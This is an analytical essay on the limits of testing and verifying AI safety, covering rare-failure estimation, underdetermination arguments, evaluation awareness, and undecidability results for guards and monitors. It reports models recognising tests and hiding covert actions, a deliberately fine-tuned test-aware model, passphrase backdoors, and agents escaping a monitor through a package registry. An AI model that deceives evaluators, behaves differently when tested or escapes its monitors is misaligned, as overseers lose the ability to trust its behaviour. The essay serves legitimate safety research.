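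For the check, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and pathogens. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. To save computation, in most of the experiments they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of sampling whole replies.

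Of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, the share was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both of these figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% would have to be off by 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, even if every forecast in the 72% was off by a full factor of ten. The absolute errors were small (the average was always below 0.02) because the probabilities were tiny. The forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

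A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole replies and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. This experiment is closer to what a developer would want to know, and its result is the best evidence in the paper that the method could be useful.

The forecasts depend on two assumptions that more careful fitting wouldn't remove. The first is that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. The second is that the line stays straight. Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of prompts takes "only slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot", but going from 90,000 to a billion is another four orders of magnitude, further than any extrapolation they could check. A line through the ten worst prompts also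 carries no information about a different kind of failure. If someone has trained a model to misbehave only when it reads a certain passphrase, the sampled prompts may all look harmless and the forecast will miss the problem.

Work published in 2026 has mostly reduced the computation needed to estimate the underlying probabilities. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, collect replies from the altered model, and weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the altered model writes a reply with probability 1/10 and the original with probability 1/100,000, that reply counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. They matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But the method needs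 access to the model's weights and can miss failures that the altered model hardly ever produces.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare events in stages, using only prompts and replies. If a tenth of prompts produce a long reply, a tenth of those produce a very long one, and a tenth of those produce an enormous one, then one prompt in 1,000 produces an enormous reply. The tester can estimate each tenth separately with modest samples. With as few as 200 runs, Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of runaway length in ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Staging works when a failure comes in degrees, as length does, but a leaked password may have no milder forms to measure first. The prompts were strings of tokens generated from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues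 say the results are for comparing models under fixed conditions, not for estimating how often users will see the behaviour.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) presents a method that learns which inputs tend to cause failures, tests those more often, and corrects the estimate for the oversampling. It reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for models that fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 times. Plain sampling would need about 100 million tests for that precision at the lower rate. That rate corresponds to 99.99% reliability, short of the 99.999% in the paper's title. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, where it calls plain sampling computationally infeasible, and proposes a way to score such estimates against known answers. These methods can greatly reduce the computation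 needed to measure a rare failure once a tester has chosen a distribution of inputs, but they don't show whether inputs from users or attackers will follow that distribution.

### Are software errors random at all?

Symons and Horner think statistics can't be trusted here, even in principle. Ordinary statistical inference assumes that the errors in a population follow a random variable, a quantity with a definite probability of falling in any given range. They argue that nothing guarantees this for software, because each "if" in a program can send it down a path with unrelated errors.

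Symons and Horner argue in *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents* that testing a sample of a program's paths cannot establish how its errors are distributed. Suppose a program's errors follow a random variable, and someone attaches a piece of code whose errors don't. A tester's finite sample might cover only the original code. The tester would then apply statistics to the combined program without knowing that they are invalid for it. Ruling this out requires testing every path, which is infeasible for all but tiny programs.

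Nicola Angius accepts much of their case but denies that it makes software special. In *Computational idealizations in software intensive science* (2014), Angius compares the problem of untested paths to the old problem of enumerative induction, which is how to justify a general law from a finite number of observed cases. Physicists say that copper conducts electricity, though they haven't tested every piece of copper either.

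This is a fair reply to the claim that software is unique, but it doesn't help a tester much. Some inductions are also safer than others. Symons and Horner point out that Newton's theory of motion has no branches, so if it works for masses of one and three kilograms, there is good reason to expect it to work for two. A program can do something entirely different at two. Neural networks fit neither picture well. They look more like physics than ordinary software if we count branches, but a single misspelled word can change the answer. A tester therefore has weaker grounds for generalising from one prompt to similar ones than a physicist has with copper.

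In reply, reliability engineers agree that a program with fixed inputs and settings isn't random, and that a design fault causes a failure every time an input that triggers it arrives. Zhao explains that the uncertainty is about the inputs, because the tester doesn't know which ones trigger failures, and which ones arrive depends on the users. Once the inputs have a probability distribution, "the system fails on this input" has a probability too, however many branches the code contains. This is always true when there are finitely many inputs, so the badly behaved piece of code that Symons and Horner imagine can't exist. If the hidden part of the program they describe accounts for a share $s$ of use, the chance that $n$ random tests all miss it is $(1-s)^n$. The rule of three uses the same expression, so its 95% bound already allows for that hidden part.

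Symons and Horner also argue that even if the errors were well behaved, the sample needed would grow exponentially with the number of paths, and that checking a large enough sample would take about $100^{100{,}000{,}000}$ seconds. That figure is for testing whether the errors follow a bell curve across all the paths. A tester who only wants to bound the failure rate doesn't need to know the shape of that distribution, and the $3/n$ bound doesn't depend on the number of paths.

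But the reply works only if the inputs have a distribution and the tester can sample from it. An aircraft's flight software encounters much the same conditions year after year, but scientists often run simulations to learn about conditions that nobody has observed, and a frontier model gets new tools, users and attackers within weeks of release. In those two cases, Symons and Horner's pessimistic conclusion is closer to the truth than their argument for it, because the tester can't reliably draw a random sample.

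## Can observation reveal which rule a model has learned?

Even if a model passed every test in a perfect random sample of its future uses, the results would fit more than one account of what it has learned. The model might always tell the truth, or it might tell the truth except in some situation that the sample missed. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues that this makes it impossible to reliably align a language model, or get it to behave in line with human values. He published the argument in the journal *AI & Society* and restated it for general readers in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*.

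### Rules that fit the same record

Arvan compares two rules: to tell humans the truth, and to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie to pursue its own goals. Everything a model did before that date fits both rules equally well. The date has now passed without a takeover, but the same rule can be written for any later year.

Arvan argues that language models are so complex that researchers must work out what a model has learned largely by observing its outputs and internal activity. For every well-behaved rule that fits those observations, he argues, infinitely many misbehaving rules fit them too. No amount of evidence can therefore show that the model has learned the well-behaved rule, and he concludes that misalignment always remains far more probable than alignment.

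The argument draws on two older puzzles. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described the first in the 1950s. Call an object "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make conflicting predictions about an emerald dug up after the date. Goodman argued that we cannot reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since people who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

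Saul Kripke published the second puzzle in 1982, in a book about Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines an operation called "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

All the sums this person has ever done fit quus as well as they fit addition. When asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125, and a sceptic objects that someone who had meant quus all along should have answered 5. Goodman asked which prediction the evidence supports, whereas Kripke's sceptic asks whether any fact, even one inside the person's head, makes it true that the person meant addition.

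Kripke's puzzle matters less for safety testing than Goodman's. A tester needs to know only what a network will output for 68 + 57, not what it "means" by a plus sign, and can find out by running it. A laptop can test the small network that adds numbers from 0 to 112 on every pair, which would reveal any hidden quus. Nobody can test a language model on every prompt, so Goodman's problem remains.

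### What the weights settle

A network differs from an emerald, however, because its rule is stored in its weights. Physicists can't look up the laws of nature and have to infer them from cases, but anyone with a network's weights can compute its response to any prompt. A white-box evaluator therefore doesn't lack evidence about which function the network computes. The hard part is working out what that function does across more prompts than anyone could run.

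Fixed weights also limit which rules a network can follow. It has no clock, so the same prompt gets the same probabilities on 31 December and 1 January. A rule that changes at midnight can only work if something in the prompt indicates the date. System prompts often include the date, but a tester can enter a false one. Arvan's claim that no research could detect such a rule in advance is therefore too strong for rules about dates. It is more plausible for his other condition, gaining power over humanity, because a tester can only simulate that.

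Arvan doesn't think that looking inside the network helps, because it only gives researchers more observations. He dismisses Anthropic's claim to have mapped concepts inside one of its models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue instead that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. They present this as a hypothesis about networks, so it could be false of the largest ones. But Arvan's proof also depends on a claim about how hard networks are to read, because it assumes that researchers must rely mostly on observation, and his conclusion is no more certain than that assumption.

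In 1994 a faulty division circuit in Intel's Pentium processor led to a recall that cost $475 million. Like Dijkstra's multiplier, a divider has too many possible inputs to test them all, so by Arvan's reasoning a reliable one would be impossible too. A reply to *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a LessWrong question that raises much the same argument, points out that Intel turned to formal verification and has not had another major recall for a design mistake since. This is evidence against the general argument, but it is only mildly encouraging about language models, because Intel's engineers designed the divider and could say exactly what it should do.

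### Does the number of bad rules matter?

The number of prompts users could give a model is finite, not "uncountably large" as Arvan says, but that doesn't help a tester much. If only 20 prompts remain untried, and the model can behave well or badly on each, there are $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible patterns of behavior, and the model behaves well on all 20 prompts in just one of them.

The fact that there are more bad rules than good ones does not by itself make a bad rule more probable. It would if all the patterns were equally likely, but then a model that had answered a billion questions correctly would still have an even chance of getting the next one wrong, which contradicts people's experience with language models.

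*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* makes this kind of objection to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He had argued that, among models that would score well in training, more have hidden goals than don't, so training should be expected, other things equal, to produce a model with hidden goals. A parallel argument implies that networks will fail on anything outside their training data, because far more of the functions that fit the data fail elsewhere than succeed. Yet networks often succeed on new inputs. One defender of counting arguments replied that we should count settings of the weights rather than functions, but conceded that nobody understands the space of settings well enough to do so.

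Physicists usually deal with grue-like rivals by preferring simpler laws. According to the LessWrong question, this works for gravity, even though the evidence also fits the theory that gravity will stop next year, but it may not work for language models, because their training can have complex unintended consequences. This concern seems right but incomplete. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was one such consequence, but training had rewarded that habit, whereas nothing in particular would have taught the model to start lying in 2027. The unintended rules to worry about are those that something in training would encourage, and there are far fewer of them than the infinitely many rules Arvan describes.

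### Bridges and people

If underdetermination ruled out reliable alignment, it would also rule out relying on Angius's copper, bridges, or people. A bridge that has stood for 50 years fits the rule "stands until next Tuesday" as well as it fits "stands". People drive over it because engineers know how steel behaves under load and how bridges usually fail. Similarly, a new employee's spotless references are consistent with both lasting honesty and honesty that ends at the first chance to steal a large sum.

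Arvan accepts the comparison with people. In Scientific American, he writes that we can get adequate behaviour from AI only the way we get it from one another, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. He also thinks language models are harder to test than bridges because they can reason strategically. A model with bad goals would do best by hiding them until it could act on them.

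Both answers depend on the kind of inference that the argument rules out. Deterrence works only if past responses to punishment predict future ones, and the rule "obeys the police until 2030" fits all the evidence so far. Arvan's evidence that models deceive people also consists of a finite number of observed cases. If those cases justify a general conclusion about what models will do, a long and varied record of good behaviour must count for something too. The argument therefore shows that observation can't make anyone certain that a model will always behave well, but it gives no reason to dismiss all confidence short of certainty. Arvan's point about strategy is a better reason to distrust tests than his point about infinity, but how much distrust it justifies depends on how models behave.

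### Thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06

Arvan's argument has a mathematical counterpart, which Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, calls the statistical barrier. Her example is a system with a single adjustable number, the threshold $\theta$. It takes an input $x$ between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if $x$ is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Its alignment score is the share of inputs on which it outputs 1:

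$$f_\theta(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad A^*(\theta) = 1-\theta.$$

A system counts as aligned if it scores at least 95%, so an aligned system's threshold is at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 scores 96% and passes, while one with a threshold of 0.06 scores 94% and fails. The two give the same output for every input except those between 0.04 and 0.06. A tester can't tell them apart without trying an input in that range, no matter how many others they try.

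Agarwal generalises this to any checker that finishes in a reasonable time, and so tries only finitely many inputs, which always leaves a gap between them. Two systems whose thresholds lie in that gap, one on each side of the pass mark, answer all the checker's queries identically, so the checker must give them the same verdict. Since approving both would make the checker unsound and rejecting both would make it incomplete, Agarwal concludes that no fast checker is both sound and complete.

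The proof assumes that the checker learns about a system only by querying it, but Agarwal's definition gives the checker the system itself. A white-box checker can read $\theta$, compare it with 0.05 and be right every time, so for this example the theorem is false unless it is restricted to black-box checkers. Finding the relevant number in a large network is harder, but that difficulty is computational, and Agarwal treats computation as a separate barrier.

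Even a black-box checker can do much better than the proof suggests. It knows that the pass mark is 0.05, so it can try the input 0.05. An output of 1 means that the threshold is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. A checker that approves exactly those systems is sound, takes one query and wrongly rejects only the system whose threshold is exactly 0.05. Agarwal calculates that a checker with $n$ queries must wrongly reject a whole range of aligned systems, at least $1/(2(n+1))$ wide. But this calculation lets an opponent move the pass mark after the checker has chosen its queries, and a checker normally knows the specification in advance. (The trick with a single query does depend on knowing that the system is a threshold. No single prompt does the same job for a language model.)

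Random sampling works here too, because the score is a proportion. With 3,000 inputs drawn evenly from the whole range, a tester who counts the zeros would correctly place each of the two systems above or below 5% about 99% of the time. Agarwal accepts that sampling can give such probabilistic assurance, and her theorem excludes only guarantees that are never wrong. The barrier is real for a black-box tester checking a claim about every input, such as "no prompt produces the address", but her example involves a much weaker claim, which allows a system to fail on one input in 20.

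She also offers an experiment as confirmation. She trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region, then checked it with interval bound propagation, which calculates guaranteed ranges for the values in each layer. The method certified up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. It uses the network's weights and doesn't query the network, so a barrier to querying can't explain the result. The ranges may just have been too loose. An exact check of this network would be easy, because the 32 neurons divide the square into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each. A computer could check the corners of every piece almost instantly.

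### When a model recognises a test

The realistic form of Arvan's worry is that a model may behave differently during tests. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls a model "evaluation-aware" if its behaviour depends on any signal correlated with being tested. Santos-Grueiro argues that an evaluation shows the tester only a limited set of interactions. If two models produce the same distribution of results over that set, no analysis of the results can separate them, whatever they do elsewhere.

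A model can meet this definition without any intention to deceive. For example, test prompts may be tidier than real ones, and the model may handle tidy prompts better. Santos-Grueiro calls this incidental awareness and contrasts it with strategic dependence, where the model uses the signal to pursue different objectives in different settings. The two can look identical during the test. The definition is so broad that it probably covers every language model to some degree, and the theorem is close to a restatement of its assumptions. The theorem still explains why running more of the same tests doesn't help, since a larger sample reduces the error in estimates of test behaviour but gives no information about behaviour that appears only outside tests.

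Santos-Grueiro produced such a split in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, using ordinary fine-tuning and no harmful training material. The fine-tuned model complied perfectly when the prompt stated openly that it was an evaluation, and behaved differently when the prompt only implied it. Because he built the split in deliberately, the experiment shows that a language model can have one, but not how often one arises by accident.

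Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, reported that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. The same month, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on training intended to stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned being tested, and experiments showed that recognising a test made covert actions rarer. The researchers could not rule out that this recognition accounted for part of the improvement.

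Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that a model passes $n$ tests, that it recognised a share $a$ of them, and that its behaviour in those is no guide to its behaviour in use. Only the remaining $(1-a)n$ tests count, and the rule of three becomes

$$p \;\lesssim\; \frac{3}{(1-a)\,n}.$$

If the model recognises 13% of the tests ($a$ = 13%), the bound barely rises, from $3/n$ to about $3.4/n$. If $a$ is 90%, it rises to $30/n$, and if the model recognises every test, there is no bound. The same reasoning limits how much of o3's improvement could be an illusion. For recognition to explain all of the improvement, the trained model would need to have recognised at least 97% of the tests and taken no covert action in any of them.

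Nobody knows $a$. We can tell that a model has recognised a test only when it writes that it has, and recognition may affect its behaviour without appearing in the text. So the 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better read as the rate of such remarks than as an estimate of $a$. The formula also assumes that the unrecognised tests are otherwise typical, which they may not be. A test that offers a dramatic chance to misbehave is probably easier to recognise than a routine question about tax, so the tests excluded because the model recognised them may be those that would have revealed the most.

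Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did to forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested. This only works for situations that users have already put a model in. Arvan's example was control of critical infrastructure, and a developer has no real conversations of that kind to replay before giving a model that control.

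## Do impossibility theorems apply to real AI models?

A tester who only observes a model's behavior can miss things that someone with the weights and unlimited computing time could work out. But several theorems seem to show that even someone with those advantages must sometimes fail. These theorems come from computability theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can and can't do, and most of them rest on a result Alan Turing proved in 1936.

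### The halting problem

A short program could check whether each even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes (4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5), and delete a company's customer database if it ever finds one that isn't. The program is harmful only if such a number exists. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that none does, and nobody has proved or refuted it. Computers have checked every even number up to $4 \times 10^{18}$ without finding an exception. To certify that the program would never delete anything, even if it ran on a computer with unlimited time and memory, someone would have to prove the conjecture.

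The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs for ever. Turing showed that no algorithm can do this in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code, then loops for ever if the verdict is "stops" and stops if the verdict is "runs for ever". Either verdict would be wrong, so no such algorithm exists.

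### Compute first, do harm afterwards

The Goldbach program follows a general recipe. Take any program $T$ and input $I$, and write a new program that runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and does something harmful if that run ever finishes:

$$\text{HaltHarm}(T,I):\quad \text{run } T \text{ on } I;\ \text{ then do harm.}$$

The new program, HaltHarm, does harm if and only if $T$ halts on $I$. Anyone with a perfect checker for harm could solve the halting problem by applying the checker to HaltHarm. No program can solve the halting problem, so no perfect checker for harm exists. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction.

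*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this reduction to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. The paper divides containment into two functions. The first decides whether running a given program on a given input will harm humans, and the second runs the program if and only if it won't. The reduction shows that no algorithm can compute the first function, so none can compute the second. The paper applies this result to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could simulate any program and would take the state of the world as its input.

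The result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The theorem rules out only a controller that stops every harmful run and allows every harmless one. A controller that blocks everything would prevent all harm, but it doesn't count as containment under the paper's definition because it also blocks harmless runs.

The assumption about simulation is also doubtful. The proof needs a machine that actually runs whatever program it receives, not just one that could. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber, "subject to strict discipline", is in effect a universal machine. But a person who can follow any instructions can also refuse to. If a machine did run every program it received, including programs that harm people, we could tell it was unsafe without a theorem.

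*On Controllability of AI* (2020), which itself argues that powerful AI is uncontainable, notes that the proof works only for arbitrary programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, adds that the argument doesn't rule out practical work on the foundations of safety. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that restricting engineers to programs they can verify would be unworkable for a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, but they don't show that these tasks require running arbitrary programs with no time limit. They also concede that people run billions of programs on their phones without a formal guarantee and are confident for practical purposes that these programs won't start a nuclear war.

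### Rice's theorem and the judge

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice generalised Turing's result to almost any question about what programs compute. Rice's theorem covers every property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property depends on a program's results and not on how its code is written. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property. The theorem covers "never outputs the forbidden address" but not "is less than 1,000 lines long".

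Amer and colleagues point out that Rice's theorem, as usually stated, doesn't quite fit agents, because a program can do damage without ever returning a result. They prove a version for the sequence of actions a program performs, again using a program that computes silently before it acts. They show that an algorithm can list all the harmful programs, by running every program for longer and longer and noting which ones do harm, but that no algorithm can list all the safe ones. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule about a program's first million steps, because anyone can check the rule by running the program for that long. A one-hour time limit would make the Goldbach program harmless on any ordinary computer, because the computer could not get near $4 \times 10^{18}$ in that time.

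In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply Rice's theorem to alignment. They assume that a judge already exists, a program $J(i,o)$ that returns "true" if $o$ is an acceptable output for the input $i$ and "false" otherwise. Even with this judge, no verifier could determine from the code of every possible model whether the judge would approve all its outputs, because someone could build a model that contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on the model's own code, and misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned".

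Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should design alignment into a system instead of trying to establish it afterwards for an arbitrary model. They propose building systems from parts that provably have the desired property, using only operations that preserve it. They would also require the system to halt, and would have the judge check the model's output and replace anything it rejects with a harmless dummy output.

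The halting requirement is easy to meet but does little by itself to make a model safe. A neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations for each token, so it always finishes, but it could still print the forbidden address before it halts. A finite chain of parts that are each proven to halt will also halt, but many other safety properties can be lost when parts are combined. For example, one component might output the address backwards, which would pass a string search, and another might harmlessly reverse any text it receives, but together they would print the address.

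A judge that checks each output gives a guarantee for any model that halts. Nobody then needs to decide whether the model itself is aligned, so the undecidability result no longer matters. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues agree that defining one is the main difficulty in practice.

### When a perfect guard exists

Amer and colleagues work out when such a judge, which they call a guard, is possible. They define a policy as a set $B$ of forbidden outputs and let the guard see both the prompt and the output. A sound guard blocks every forbidden output, a permissive guard passes every permitted one, and an exact guard does both. They prove that if a model can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if $B$ is decidable.

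If $B$ is decidable, an exact guard exists, because it can run the algorithm that decides $B$. Conversely, if an exact guard exists, we can use it to decide whether any string $w$ is forbidden. We run the model on one combination of prompt and random seed after another until it outputs $w$, which must happen eventually because the model can produce every string. We then give the guard that prompt and $w$, and its verdict is the answer. So if $B$ is undecidable, no exact guard exists.

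An undecidable policy also makes every guard wrong about infinitely many outputs. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could correct them with a list of exceptions, and the corrected guard would decide the policy. A sound guard for such a policy must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs. Using a language model as the guard doesn't help. Even a guard that makes random choices is wrong at least half the time on some output.

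Checking a text for banned phrases is decidable, and so is checking it for many patterns of words, because a simple program can scan the text once and report any match. The forbidden address can be caught this way. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 implies that no guard can block every false statement of arithmetic and pass every true one, although an exact guard does exist for statements that involve addition but not multiplication. A guard also can't sort all programs into those that would do harm and those that wouldn't.

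Amer and colleagues also consider a policy against messages that would lead the recipient to do something harmful. This policy is undecidable if the recipient faithfully carries out any program encoded in a message, with unlimited time and memory. No human does that, and Amer and colleagues say that the result "is not a theorem about persuasion". A ban on "harmful advice" is therefore not known to be undecidable. It is too vague to classify, and a precise version might be decidable or undecidable. The theorem also applies to each output separately, so it doesn't cover an attacker who combines several permitted answers into something forbidden.

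### Watching actions

A guard evaluates a program before it runs, while a monitor can stop the program before any action as it runs. Amer and colleagues prove a matching theorem for monitors. An exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite sequences of actions are forbidden. This condition is easy to meet when the policy is a list of harmful actions, since the monitor only has to stop the program when its next action is on the list. For example, a monitor can block the database program's delete command without settling Goldbach's conjecture, which an exact guard would have to do before the program ran.

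Isolating an agent behind a monitor works only if the monitor sees every action and can stop it. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to Kang and Kim, the agents got out through a package registry, a service for downloading software. The tests had treated the registry as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim conclude that isolation replaces a universal claim about the agent with one about the monitor, that every way out passes through it. When there are few ways out, engineers can list and check them, which is much easier than checking everything the agent might do.

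A monitor has no advantage over a guard if the harm is in the content of something the agent hands over. Suppose an agent emails the Goldbach program to a customer, who runs it on an unmonitored machine. Sending email is an ordinary action, so the monitor would have to determine whether the attachment is harmful, which is the same undecidable problem a guard has.

### Better searches for failures

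Developers increasingly use AI models to look for weaknesses in software and in other models. Kang and Kim ask whether a sufficiently good searcher could get around undecidability. In their setup, a proposer suggests possible attacks on a program, and a checker tries each one. The verdict is "unsafe" if an attack works and "safe" if none has worked by the time a preset budget runs out.

The "unsafe" verdicts are always right, because the successful attack proves them. But if no algorithm can decide which programs are unsafe, the "safe" verdicts are wrong for infinitely many programs. If they were wrong for only finitely many, adding a list of those exceptions would again turn the method into an algorithm that decides safety. The proof holds however good the proposer is, whether it tries attacks in alphabetical order or was trained on every known exploit. Without a budget, a search that tries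 every possible attack would eventually find one against each unsafe program, but it would run for ever on the safe ones.

This result doesn't make a better proposer less valuable in practice, because developers want to find more attacks within the same budget. It is also possible that nobody would ever use any of the infinitely many unsafe programs that escape detection.

Kang and Kim go further, arguing that a system that has passed every test but has no proof of safety is "assured of nothing" about the next input. This follows because they define assurance as something that doesn't come in degrees. By that definition, passing three million random tests gives no more assurance about the next input than passing one, even though it puts a bound on the failure rate.

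Kang and Kim compare this with mathematics, where OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written manuscripts in October 2026. There too, a model proposes candidates, and a program checks the proofs in many of the manuscripts. But a mathematician wants the search to succeed and loses only computing time if it fails, whereas a security team hopes its search for an attack will fail and then relies on that failure as if it showed that no attack exists.

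### One program or all programs?

Undecidability does not rule out proofs about particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues describe the busy beaver problem to show how hard it is to predict even tiny programs, but it is also a good example of this. The problem is to find the largest number of symbols that a Turing machine (Turing's simplified model of a computer) with a given number of internal states can write before it halts. No algorithm solves this for every number of states. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote in 2016, the record for five states was 4,098 symbols after 47,176,870 steps, and there were about 40 machines that nobody had proved would run for ever.

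In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining five-state machines with a computer-checked proof, which showed that the record was the maximum. But such problems quickly become unmanageable as states are added. By 2016, the six-state record was already more than $10^{18,267}$ symbols.

In any given theory, some safe programs have no proof of safety. Otherwise, a computer could decide whether any program is safe by alternating between searching for an attack and searching for a proof until one search succeeded, and no computer can do that for every program. Engineers can reduce the risk of writing a safe program that has no proof by designing the program and its proof together, as Kang and Kim recommend, but nobody designs a trained network's weights that way.

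Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that there is a limit on individual outputs too. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits themselves will print them. Let $P(x)$ mean that $x$, which encodes an input, an output and a policy, complies with the policy. Hasan proves that for any fixed and sound proof system, and any large enough $n$, no statement of the form

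$$P(x) \;\wedge\; K(x) > n$$

has a proof. Suppose that one did for $n$ = 1,000,000 bits. A program could go through all possible proofs until it found one for a statement of this form, and then print the $x$ in that statement. If the proof-searching part takes 100,000 bits, the whole program needs only about 20 more to specify $n$. It would then print a string that supposedly requires more than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

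The proof is valid, but Hasan's conclusion doesn't follow from it. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that the claim that $x$ is complex has no proof, so the claim that $x$ is complex and complies has none either. Compliance by itself may still be easy to prove. If the policy forbids only the address, a string search through a million random characters proves in a fraction of a second that they comply. Hasan sensibly proposes attaching a separate proof of compliance to each output, but if his conclusion were right, this would also fail whenever one fixed system had to check all the proofs.

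### Real computers are finite

Turing's machines have unlimited memory, but a deployed language model has fixed weights, a maximum prompt length and limited numerical precision. Agarwal acknowledges that such a model therefore falls outside Rice's theorem. If the decoder always picks the top token and the arithmetic is repeatable, an algorithm can decide whether the model ever outputs the forbidden address by trying every prompt. This takes $2^n$ runs for inputs of $n$ bits. With a limit of a million tokens, that is the $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ prompts counted earlier.

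Limiting the length of replies makes a perfect guard possible in the same weak sense. If replies can't exceed a certain length, there are finitely many forbidden ones, so an exact guard exists for any policy. It could be a table with the right verdict for each possible reply, but the theorem gives no method for filling in the table. For example, Goldbach's conjecture can be stated in about one line in the language of arithmetic. One possible table marks it as true and another marks it as false. One of those verdicts must be right, but a developer can't tell which. Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can produce the right guard for every length limit.

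Melo and colleagues reply to the point about finite memory that checking one computer takes a much larger one, which needs an even larger one to check it, and so on forever. This is a fair objection to checking every state, but a proof doesn't have to be larger than the system it covers. The inductive proof that a guard never releases the address takes a few sentences and covers more replies than any computer could list. The adversarial model that Melo and colleagues describe also has to contain a copy of the verifier, so it can't be smaller than the verifier. A developer who writes a verifier after training a model doesn't have to worry that the model already contains it. The halting problem is therefore not a barrier to checking a single model with a length limit, but the amount of computation needed still is.

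Agents are closer to Turing's machines, because they can write to external storage and run programs of their own. Amer and colleagues note that some idealised models with external memory can carry out any computation, but that this alone doesn't show a system can produce the outputs their theorem requires. For code, the requirement is fairly easy to meet, because the Goldbach program is a few lines long and any current coding model can write it. Undecidability therefore limits a guard that must judge arbitrary code exactly and without running it. A developer can avoid the problem by limiting how long programs may run, monitoring what they do, or accepting that the guard will block some harmless code.

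### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

A guard that is wrong about infinitely many outputs might almost never be wrong in use, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but only ten among the first billion whole numbers. Amer and colleagues prove that for any policy, any probability distribution over outputs and any positive $\delta$, there is a sound guard that blocks permitted outputs with a probability of less than $\delta$. For example, if $\delta$ is one in 1,000, the guard can use a finite collection of outputs that makes up more than 99.9% of what the model produces. It passes the permitted outputs in that collection and blocks everything else, so it never passes a forbidden output and wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 outputs.

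As with the table of verdicts, someone would still have to work out which outputs in the collection are permitted. But the result shows that undecidability can't establish a minimum error rate for ordinary use. A developer who wants to know how often a guard fails has to measure it, despite the problems of sampling and of attackers who choose their inputs.

### Limits on efficient checking

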